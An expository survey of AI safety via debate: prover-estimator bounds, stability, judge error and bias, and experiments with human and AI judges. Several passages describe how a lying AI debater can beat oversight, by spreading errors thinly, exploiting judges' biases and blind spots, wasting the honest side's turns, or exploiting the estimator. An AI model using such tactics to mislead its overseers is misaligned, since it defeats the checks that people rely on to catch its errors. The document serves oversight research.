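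The factor 2^(3q) is the product of three factors of 2^q. The number of corrections is proportional to 2^q, each correction adjusts 2^q probabilities, and Bob has to write out all 2^q of them. Each extra subclaim per split therefore multiplies the bound by about eight. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so q has to stay small and fixed as the questions get longer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say Bob needs "only slightly more compute" than Alice, which understates the difference for anything beyond very small splits.

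η also has to be small compared with the honest reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), or the bound would allow a liar to earn as much as an honest prover. In the accounts example, setting η to a tenth of the honest reward gives a circuit size of about 10²¹, before multiplying by n or any hidden constant. Bob could check all 1,000 receipts with far less work, and he could produce the right estimates with a few lines of arithmetic. The formula is an upper limit that covers every possible Alice, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a particular debate.

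The bound is more informative about how the required computation grows with depth. If η shrinks along with the honest reward, the bound grows roughly as ρ^(2d), while checking every branch takes q^d steps. So for deep arguments, the bound is lower than the number of steps for exhaustive checking only if ρ² is less than q. This condition fails for the accounts, where both ρ and q are 10. It holds if each claim rests on three true pieces of evidence, any two of which would be enough. In that case, ρ is 1.5, and the bound grows by a factor of about 2.25 with each level, compared with 3 for exhaustive checking.

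### Why Alice has to commit first

The Bob in the theorem is built from Alice's strategy, so he may fail against a different one. In the prime example, he says 48% for every odd number because Alice can only recognise even numbers. Suppose she also learns to recognise multiples of three. Of the 17 odd multiples of three up to 100, only the number 3 is prime. Bob then has to change his estimates, because if he still says 48% for these numbers, Alice can call that too high and gain 0.42 of the stake on average.

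Changing Alice's strategy also changes which claims come up. From round 2 onwards, the proof averages over the subclaims that this Alice creates and selects. Estimates that work for one prover's subclaims may be badly off for another's.

The result therefore concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then plays the best reply to it. Alice commits first and picks the strategy that earns her the most, expecting Bob to reply as well as he can. If she lies, she loses most of the opening reward against such a reply, so she does best to answer correctly.

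The corrected paper makes this precise. Suppose Alice lacks a suitable honest argument for at most a share 2ε of the questions, and each debater's average reward is within ε/ρ^(d+1) of the best available. Alice then answers less than a share 5ε of the questions wrongly, which is under 5% when ε is 1%. The 5ε is the sum of 2ε for the questions without a suitable argument, ε for the slack in the soundness bound, and 2ε for the two debaters' small departures from best play.

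The condition on best play is strict. With ρ = 10 and three splits, as in the accounts example, each debater's average has to be within a millionth of the best possible, even though a debater can lose or gain almost 1 on a single final check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training, so that she always learns from debates in which his strategy is close to the best reply to hers. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports experiments in which the trained agents instead settled on degenerate strategies, some of which exploited weaknesses in the estimator.

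### Averages and single questions

The soundness theorem limits Alice's average reward over a fixed distribution of questions, but it does not guarantee that a lie will lose on any particular question. Suppose Alice claims that each of 1,000 companies has correct accounts, when each set of accounts has one wrong entry in an unpredictable place. She always says Bob's final estimate is too low. If we ignore the random draws in the middle rounds, which average out, she gets 0.001 on each of about 999 companies, ten times the reward for an honest "no", and loses 0.999 on the remaining one.

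So the judge can't tell from the score of one debate whether Alice told the truth. Her score varies by about 0.03 from debate to debate, so measuring her average to within 0.0001, the size of the honest reward, would take roughly 100,000 debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the payoff is only imperfectly correlated with correctness, but they claim that it gives the debaters the right incentives over many questions. This is useful for training but gives little assurance about one important answer.

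The average also depends on which questions people ask. If most of the wrong entries in a new batch of accounts are in December, Bob's habit of spreading his doubt evenly no longer matches where the errors are. If Alice notices the pattern first, she can profit from it until Bob notices it too.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed that some kind of average-case analysis was necessary. In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, showed that a different protocol doesn't need it for the same class of problems. In their protocol, Alice splits the claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob wins immediately if he can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using weights calculated from how the answers combine, and the debate continues there.

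For the accounts, this means Bob chooses each of the ten parts with equal probability at every split. Whatever Alice does, he has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the wrong entry. In general, his chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^d per debate. The same honest strategy works against any strategy Alice uses, so neither debater has to commit first. Bob only needs to understand how Alice's argument fits together, not what she knows or even which of her answers are likely to be wrong.

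The drawback is that the debate must be repeated many times. Bob would need about 690 debates for an even chance of exposing the one wrong entry, and about 6,900 for a 99.9% chance, while checking all the receipts would take 1,000 steps. Repetition takes less work than checking everything when ρ^d is much smaller than q^d. Li and colleagues also prove that if asking questions is the only way to learn about human judgement, any protocol of this kind needs on the order of ρ^d questions to settle such an argument reliably.

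Preventing lies from winning is also the easier half of the problem. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes pointed out that a judge could do this by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then also reject honest arguments that look obfuscated.

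## Stability: which true arguments the honest prover can win

A judge who never accepts a lie is useful only if she also accepts some true arguments. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee this if honest Alice's argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim in it. Buhl and colleagues assume stability in their safety case, so the practical value of debate depends a good deal on how many real arguments are stable.

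### How much an error can grow

Stability limits how much errors about the subclaims can grow on the way up to the main claim. Let z be the list of correct answers to the subclaims and M the fixed rule that turns such a list into an answer to the main claim. Let z′ be a random list of answers, such as one drawn from Bob's estimates. The split is ρ-stable if, for every way of drawing z′,

P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ · maxᵢ P[z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ].

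So if Bob is off by at most one percentage point on each subclaim, the resulting estimate for the main claim is off by at most ρ points. This must hold even if Bob thinks the subclaims are either all true or all false.

A chain of q true claims, all of which must hold, has ρ = q. If Bob's estimates give each claim probability ε of being false, then they give the chain probability at most qε of failing, the sum of the separate probabilities. Bob can reach this limit by saying that exactly one claim is false with probability qε, and that each claim is equally likely to be the false one.

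Suppose a claim holds if more than half of 90 studies support it, and 60 do. The claim fails only if at least fifteen of the 60 fail. If each fails with probability ε, an average of 60ε fail, so the probability that fifteen or more fail is at most 60ε/15 = 4ε. Bob can reach this limit by claiming that fifteen randomly chosen supporting studies fail together with probability 4ε. A two-thirds majority therefore has ρ = 4.

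By the same reasoning, if s subclaims are true and the main claim needs at least t of them, then in general ρ = s/(s − t + 1). So ρ depends on how many subclaims are true as well as on how many the main claim needs. Li and colleagues give an example in which 50 out of 99 papers support a claim, and losing any one of the 50 reverses the majority. In that case, ρ is 50.

Li and colleagues also show that stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in complexity theory. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if getting all of them wrong at once would flip the main answer. Each subclaim is given a weight, and ρ is the smallest total weight for which every sensitive block weighs at least 1. In the chain, every link is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, for a total of q. Each of the 60 supporting studies needs a weight of only 1/15, for a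 total of 4.

### The completeness theorem

Suppose Alice has a ρ-stable argument for all but a share γ of the questions, and for all but a share γ she can answer every subclaim in the argument. By the completeness theorem, honest play then earns her an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least a share 1 − 2γ of the questions, where d is the number of splits. The average is taken only over the random draws within a debate, so the guarantee applies to each of these questions separately. It holds however much computing power Bob has.

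Alice needs only one stable argument per question. Other arguments for the same answer can be fragile, as long as she learns not to use them.

In each round, honest Alice works out the right answers to all the subclaims and leads the debate to the one where Bob is furthest from the truth. She never writes out the whole argument, but she has to know the right answers wherever the debate goes.

This requirement can fail even when Alice is sure of her conclusion. She knows that RSA-2048 is composite, but she can't argue for this by splitting the range of possible factors, because she would have to say which half contains a factor, and she doesn't know.

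In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving explained why stability would mean little without this second condition. Algebraic encodings can spread the content of any argument over a vast number of redundant questions, so there is always plenty of evidence to vote on. But a debater who understands the original argument may not know how to answer questions about the encoded one.

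### Why the guaranteed reward is so small

Bob can spread a lie across many claims so that he is only slightly wrong about each one. Suppose every claim in an argument with five splits rests on 60 of 90 studies, and Bob gives Alice's true main claim a 0% chance. To stay consistent, he can say that fifteen random supporting studies fail together, which makes him wrong by 25 percentage points on each of the 60. At the next split he can spread those 25 points in the same way and be wrong by only 6.25 points. By the time the judge rules, he is off by 1/1,024. The final stake is 1, so he loses an average of 1/1,024 by lying.

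The lying prover's penalty is the same no matter when he drops the lie, because the stakes grow by a factor of four each round, exactly as fast as he can shrink the error.

The opening reward, which Alice gets when Bob accepts her correct answer, can't be larger than this, because otherwise Bob would do better to deny true claims and take the smaller penalty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set the opening reward at 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 in this example. If every claim were a chain of twelve, ρ would be 12 and the reward would be 1/2,985,984.

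### When a stable argument saves work

The small honest reward also determines how much computation Bob may need. The slack in the soundness bound has to be smaller than this reward, so the bound on Bob's circuit grows at least as fast as ρ^(2(d+1)). The table compares ρ^(2(d+1)) with q^d, the number of entries at the bottom of the argument, for five splits. It omits the other factors in the bound.

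| What each claim rests on | ρ | Guaranteed reward | ρ^(2(d+1)) | Entries to check, q^d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 claims, all needed | 12 | 1 in 3 million | 8.9 trillion | 248,832 |
| 99 studies, 50 in support | 50 | 1 in 15.6 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 9.5 billion |
| 90 studies, 60 in support | 4 | 1 in 4,096 | 16.8 million | 5.9 billion |
| 3 true pieces of evidence, any 2 enough | 1.5 | 1 in 11 | 130 | 243 |

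In the last two rows, ρ² is below q, which is necessary for a saving on deep arguments, but the omitted factors are too large to ignore. For 90 studies, the factor 2^(3q) alone has 82 digits. For three pieces of evidence it is only 512, but once the factors q and d² are also included, the bound doesn't fall below 3^d until there are 57 splits. By then the full argument has more than 10²⁷ entries, and the bound on Bob's circuit is nearly as large. The bound may be far larger than the circuit Bob needs, but it doesn't establish a saving at any realistic size in either case.

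Li and colleagues' later protocol, which takes on the order of ρ^d debates, does much better on stable arguments. For the 90 studies, it needs about a thousand debates, times a modest factor for confidence, instead of 5.9 billion checks. For the chain of twelve, ρ equals q, so the protocol saves nothing, and their lower bound implies that no other protocol of this kind can do much better.

### The error in the first version

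The first preprint, from 2025, defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit three new co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, with finding and fixing the error.

The old definition used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to the subclaims before it. It applied only if Bob's estimates were close to the truth after every possible sequence of earlier answers. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, meaning each subclaim's overall chance of being true.

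The difference matters when Bob says subclaims fail together. Suppose eleven pieces of evidence are all true and the main claim needs six of them. Bob says there is a 95% chance that all eleven hold and a 5% chance that all eleven fail. Each of his marginal estimates is only five points off. But he also says that if the first piece fails, the second is certain to fail, and that conditional estimate is off by 100 points.

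The old definition therefore gave no guarantee about this Bob. Yet in 19 debates out of 20, the random draw makes the first piece hold, and Alice never sees an estimate more than five points off, so she has no large error to pursue. His estimates still put the main claim off by five points. Under the old definition, errors that small in the subclaims were supposed to shrink by at least half by the time they reached the main claim.

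The July 2026 version no longer assumes that errors shrink. The factor ρ is now always at least 1, because Bob can make every subclaim fail together, and the stakes grow fast enough to offset errors that grow by a factor of ρ at each level. Chains, which were previously excluded, now qualify if the designer sets ρ equal to q and accepts the tiny reward.

### Evidence that fails together

The first preprint also described a way to make arguments stable. If every human judgement in an argument rested on enough independent pieces of evidence, majority votes at each level would keep the errors small. John von Neumann had used the same idea in 1956 to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The number of pieces needed per judgement more than tripled with each level, so an argument with five levels needed over 243 for every judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cautioned that nobody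 could confirm that the evidence was independent just by querying the oracle.

A 2026 post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, examines cases where the evidence isn't independent. If each of the eleven pieces in the earlier example has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a majority vote goes wrong about once in 170,000 times. If all eleven rely on the same flawed source, the vote goes wrong 5% of the time, and a thousand more pieces from that source wouldn't help. Checking the pieces one by one doesn't reveal the problem, since each is still wrong only 5% of the time. Even if the errors have a correlation of just 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces.

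For a given error rate, a flaw that ruins six random pieces at a time is worse than one that ruins everything at once, which the post presents as the worst case. If each piece has a 5% error rate, the six-piece flaw overturns the vote 9.2% of the time, compared with 5% for the flaw that ruins everything. Six errors are enough to overturn the vote, so ruining more pieces raises the error rate without changing the result.

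The corrected paper does not contain the construction that the post criticises. Its new stability condition allows for evidence that fails together, because the condition has to hold for every way of drawing the answers. For the eleven pieces, ρ is 11/6, and 11/6 times 5% is the same 9.2%. The completeness theorem therefore still holds despite the objection. But the paper no longer has a general method for turning ordinary arguments into stable ones, and showing that her evidence is independent no longer helps an honest Alice.

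The post's concern still applies to the judge. ρ limits the effect of Bob's errors about what the judge would say, but if the judge is wrong about all eleven pieces, the wrong answer counts as correct under the theorem. As a partial defence, the post suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates and distrusting votes where it is too high, though a patient adversary could build a clean record first.

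### The honest arguments that lose

In a longer exchange under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes objected that a judge can get soundness by also rejecting honest arguments that look obfuscated. Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it should change many minds about the underlying problem, or that the new protocol solved the examples from 2020. Barnes also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. The corrected version keeps the title, though its abstract now claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

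Jacob Pfau replied that if obfuscation now threatens only completeness, that should be significant news to most people who know about the problem. Barnes answered that obfuscation had always been a completeness problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that Alice loses, even when she is right, if all her efficient arguments are unstable. They say this is unavoidable because their protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of that kind. Barnes seems right that this leaves the original problem open. A judge who always says "no" is also sound, and the protocol improves on that judge only for questions with stable arguments, so its usefulness depends on how common such questions are.

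Nobody has measured this. Barnes found it easy to think of counterexamples, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any translated texts, but acknowledged that they might be rare. The honest debaters in the physics experiments may also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built stronger arguments from several independent lines of evidence.

Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. The UK AI Security Institute, where Irving then worked, hoped to run more debates between people and build datasets that test for obfuscation, because most experiments since 2020 had been too small to detect it. Pfau suggested one such test, in which debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses another named theorem. The debaters see the proof and the judge doesn't. Each debater has to argue from what would make a proof natural or clear, and Pfau wasn't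 sure what would count as independent evidence.

Barnes read the definition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The 2025 definition did exclude such arguments. The corrected definition allows them in principle, but they save no work, so the objection still holds in practice.

Barnes would prefer a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there were one. Experts can often see at once that a proposed lemma is wrong, even in a long proof that depends on every lemma. A judge who knew that the debaters would have found any flaw could trust the proof despite its fragility. Li and colleagues raise the related possibility that a protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but leave it open.

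### A proof, a lawsuit and a code review

A mathematical proof is a chain. Suppose Alice divides a correct 3,125-line proof into fifths and repeats this until she reaches single lines. That takes five splits with ρ = 5, and her guaranteed reward is 1 in 15,625. Checking one line at random would give a better chance, 1 in 3,125, of finding the only mistake in a faulty proof.

A second proof of the same theorem doesn't help her. Suppose she has two correct proofs of 100 lines each. Bob can say that each proof has an error in one random line. His probability for any given line is then off by only one percentage point, but he gives the theorem no chance of being true, so ρ is still 100. A mathematician would find two unrelated proofs more convincing than one, but the corrected definition can't account for their being unrelated.

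Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural requirement for fuzzy human judgements, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise claims. That is reasonable for a review of 99 studies, but a proof can depend on every line and still be sound. For mathematical subclaims, they suggest replacing debate with the proof checker Lean, which works if somebody can state the subclaim formally.

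Alice's task is much easier when she is the critic. If she says that a proof is wrong and knows which line is faulty, ρ is 1, because only an error about that line could overturn her case.

A lawsuit mixes chains and votes. Suppose a claimant has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage, and has five sound pieces of evidence for each, any three of which would be enough. Each element has a ρ of 5/3. All four elements are necessary, so the total ρ for the twenty pieces is 20/3, or about 6.7. ρ² is about 44, which is above 20, so the bound for prover-estimator debate shows no saving. Li and colleagues' protocol could still save some work, because ρ itself is below 20.

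An argument can have a low ρ even if its evidence is poor. If causation depended on one witness instead of five pieces of evidence, that element would contribute 1 to the total rather than 5/3. The judge's ruling on the witness would settle causation, whether or not the witness was reliable.

In code review, stability depends on what Alice claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a reviewer who can't find the bugs but can estimate where they are likely to be and ask for tests. Alice then needs enough tests to be convincing as a whole, even if Bob doubts each one. If she claims that her program passes at least 270 of 300 representative tests, and it passes all of them, ρ is 300/31, or about 9.7. ρ² is then about 94, which is below 300, so the claim meets the condition on ρ² and q.

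The claim that the program has no security hole is a chain, because one bad line makes it false. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs that neither the programmer nor the reviewer can locate, so Bob is right to give a low probability to the claim that it is correct. If Alice wrote an equally large function without a mistake, she would still have to defend every line, and if Bob gave her claim a low probability too, the theorem wouldn't guarantee her a reward at any ρ low enough to save work.

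## The judge: how human error affects the honest side

Even if Alice is honest and her argument is stable, she needs the judge to rule correctly at the end. Suppose a company's accounts are correct, but the judge wrongly believes that a payment made on 31 December belongs in the next year's accounts. Bob points to that entry, the judge rejects it, and Alice loses.

This is the right result under the theorems, because they define the "true" answer by the judge's own rulings. Bob therefore counts as the honest debater, and his strategy wins, as the theorems guarantee.

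The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon". The debate theorems prove that the reduction works but assume human judgment is reliable.

### Random and systematic error

Some errors are random, as when a tired judge misreads a receipt that a colleague would have read correctly. If each judge errs 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of eleven judges errs only 1.2% of the time. The stochastic oracle in doubly-efficient debate represents this kind of variation, and taking the majority answer over repeated queries makes the resulting error rate small.

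Repetition makes a shared error worse. If 60% of people have the wrong idea about payments on 31 December, a majority vote of eleven people is wrong 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

AI judges share many of their errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible three-member jury from five strong AI judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes.

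Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured a systematic error in human judges. They had AI systems write 68 debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a known bias. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The rhetoric moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Such rhetoric may usually have less effect, since the researchers kept only debates in which it had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. An honest debater could use the same tricks, so they don't inherently favour lies, but they make winning a less reliable sign of being right. Adding more judges would not remove this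 error, because it shifts their verdicts in the same direction.

Training can make systematic errors more common. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimising AI systems against human review concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A debater rewarded for winning has the same incentive to look for the judge's blind spots.

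### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a partial defence. In the usual model, the program M must give a safe answer even though the real people it consults make mistakes. M can deal with random errors by asking several people, but it can avoid a systematic error only by asking different questions. Irving thinks a developer is more likely to have a program that would be safe if people made only random errors, and asks how to protect that program against systematic ones.

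The defence assumes that people answer wrongly on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, though nobody knows which ones. In symbols, with H(x) as the human answer to question x,

P[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

Alice then argues that a statement is true, Bob tries to refute her, and Bob gets an extra power:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as rejected.
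2. The rule may mark at most a share ε of the questions in μ.
3. Whenever the debate consults a person on a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes.

If people's mistakes fit within ε, Bob can mark exactly the questions they get wrong and correct the answers. But he can also mark questions that people answer correctly. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives any set of errors within ε.

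Suppose a claim needs support from more than half of 90 studies. Only 40 support it, but people would misread ten others and count 50. Bob corrects those ten answers and Alice loses, as she should. Now suppose 60 studies do support the claim, so Bob has to overturn fifteen. If μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, he can mark only ten, and Alice wins. If ε is 1%, he can mark 100, enough to reject every study, and Alice loses even though her claim is true. The defence that protects the judge from false claims therefore also defeats some true ones.

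In the comments, Wei Dai raised a more extreme form of this problem. If μ covers all possible questions evenly, the questions that matter in any one debate are a tiny share of the total, so Bob may be able to rewrite all of them. Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε without known right answers to compare people's answers with.

Irving gave two replies to the question about ε. Sometimes a larger team of experts with more time can give better answers, which a developer can compare with the ordinary ones. Otherwise, the developer could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this second option "isn't amazing". The option sets ε by how much interference honest arguments can withstand, which may be less than the error people actually make.

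The choice of μ also matters because people may be wrong on only 0.1% of the questions they normally encounter but on most of the questions that trained debaters ask them. A developer can watch the debaters to see which questions they ask, but still has to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

Bob's rule is also far too large to write down, since it covers every possible question. Irving suggests using the method of cross-examination to ask Cliff, a copy of Bob saved before the debate, about each question separately. The judge samples questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. But Cliff has to work out in advance which human answers to distrust, and this could be very hard. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee holds when the debaters have limited computing power, because they can then allow only for sets of errors that are simple enough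 to describe efficiently.

### An accurate judge who sees too little

The truth can also lose before a judge who makes no mistake about any individual fact. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model the world as an endless list of features, each a number from 0 to 1. The question asks for the value of a function f of these features, also between 0 and 1. The debate goes like this:

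1. Both debaters see every feature, and each gives an answer, a₁ or a₂.
2. They take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge can check a feature, so lying about one doesn't pay.
3. The judge forms a belief f̂, the average value of f over all worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by how likely each world was beforehand.
4. The first debater scores |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second scores the negative of that. Whoever gave the answer closer to the judge's belief wins.

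If f depends on at most N features, optimal debaters give the right answer, because either of them can reveal every relevant feature alone. With one more relevant feature, the worst-case error can be as large as possible, and for some questions the average error is one half.

For example, suppose a contract is sound only if ten conditions hold. Each condition had a 50% chance of holding, and all ten do hold. Each debater can reveal five facts. One debater reveals that five of the conditions hold, and the other reveals irrelevant facts. Five conditions remain unknown, so the judge gives the contract a 1 in 32 chance of being sound, or about 3%. Both debaters can foresee this, so they do best to answer 3%, although the right answer is 100%.

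This judge doesn't consider why the debaters chose their facts. A judge who did would accept the contract in the vacation debate, reasoning that an opponent who knew of a failed condition would have revealed it. That reasoning doesn't help when the question is whether an odd number of ten switches are on, because no single switch counts for either side. If each switch was equally likely to be on or off, the judge's belief stays at 50% until every switch is known. If most switches are normally off but these are all on, each switch a debater reveals makes the judge confident of the opposite answer, so the last speaker has a large advantage.

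A dishonest debater can also use up the honest side's turns by raising unlikely problems with equally unlikely remedies, much as Alice raised the passport and Bob answered with the expedited service. If each remedy takes three turns to explain, four such problems take more than ten rounds.

Debate does better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Kovařík and Carey measure the judge's belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Independent evidence adds up on this scale, so each debater plays the strongest pieces first, and the speaking order makes no difference. But a short debate favours the side with a few strong points. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, the true claim has ten pieces of evidence of strength 1, and the false claim has three of strength 2. With all the evidence, the judge would give the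 true claim a 98% chance. After three rounds the judge gives it 5%, and it doesn't pass 50% until the seventh round.

Kovařík and Carey derive a practical test from their model. If swapping the speaking order would move the judge's final belief from 30% to 70%, at least one of those beliefs is 20 points or more from the truth. A large difference between the two beliefs therefore suggests that the debate isn't leading the judge to the truth.

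In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But each story kept the same order throughout, with the culprit's accuser going first in two stories and second in the other two. The gap may therefore reflect a difference in difficulty between the two pairs of stories rather than an effect of speaking order.

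The debaters in this model can only reveal individual facts. They can't make broad claims for the opponent to challenge, and Kovařík and Carey think that ability is probably critical to debate's success. A broad claim would settle the contract question in one round, since Alice could claim that all ten conditions hold and Bob would have to name one that fails. The model is therefore a better guide to debates in which each side lists evidence than to the recursive debates in the theorems.

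### People and AI models as judges

The theorems guarantee that the honest debater wins against every opponent. Experiments measure only how often the honest debater wins against the debaters the researchers chose, at their level of skill. They can show whether honesty has an advantage in those debates, but they can't rule out that a more skilled liar would win.

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported one of the more careful experiments of this kind in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, with three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose the statement they thought was true, once before the debate and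 again afterwards. The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one of the statements, true or false, while the judge asks questions.

The study included 507 people across five conditions. With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

That is encouraging but not strong evidence. The debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen even if everyone had tossed a coin after the debate, whereas the consultancy group could not have improved that way. After the intervention, the two groups were about nine points apart, and with roughly 100 people in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. More confident people were right more often, however. Among people who judged after a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups,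 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those at least 75% confident.

The results for AI judges varied widely. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no starting beliefs, with the human result for comparison.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
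| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges listed, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had few errors to correct. When Carro and colleagues instead told the models to start from a correct or a mistaken belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. The paper's title is too sweeping, because some AI judges did correct themselves.

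Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. In seven-member panels made up of copies of one model, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Expanding the panels from three members to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. This fits the earlier point that extra judges help only if they make different mistakes.

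The debaters in this study had to defend statements the researchers had written. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that this tests how debate performs on average, and that a debater free to search for the most convincing falsehood might do better. In the 2018 experiment with digits, the liar did win more often when it did not have to commit to one false answer.

### A critic for a weaker judge

A developer who trains on debate uses the judge's verdicts as rewards, so the verdicts need to be accurate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested the accuracy of such verdicts on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles, whose answers a program can check. A proposer solved each problem and defended its solution. A critic, another instance of the same model, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the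 solution was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

The table shows the change in macro-F1, which weights right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had checked the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked: without critic → with critic |
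|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

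Where debate helped, it mostly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions, which is useful in training because approval rewards the mistake. But the judge scored within three points of the critic, so it gained the critic's skill at spotting errors without going far beyond it, whereas a judge in the theorems can. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

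Earlier experiments also suggest that debate helps most when the debaters have information the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design, with comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and people judged better than AI models did. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when nothing was hidden, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

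The judge may also bring knowledge that the AI systems lack. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which some simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They concluded that the human evaluators' extra knowledge had probably contributed to the positive results. That advantage shrinks as models learn more, so such results may not carry over to stronger systems.

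### When the debaters are much stronger than the judge

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the gap between overseer and overseen affects whether oversight succeeds. Their debate experiment paired 13 language models as judges and debaters, using 20 questions from each of four datasets. In each debate, one model argued both sides for three rounds, and the judge won by choosing the correct side.

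They gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, on the Elo scale used in chess. The judge's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((debater's rating − judge's rating)/400)).

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. On three of the four datasets, more capable models were better judges but no better at making the judge choose wrongly. They expected the second result because the debate is adversarial, and a stronger model argues better for both the truth and the lie.

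Engels and colleagues modelled oversight in stages to estimate what happens with larger gaps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and every stage has to succeed. If two stages each succeed 80% of the time, the whole process succeeds 64% of the time. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, their best estimate of debate's success rate was 51.7%, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% for the three other oversight games. Success rates generally fell as the gap grew.

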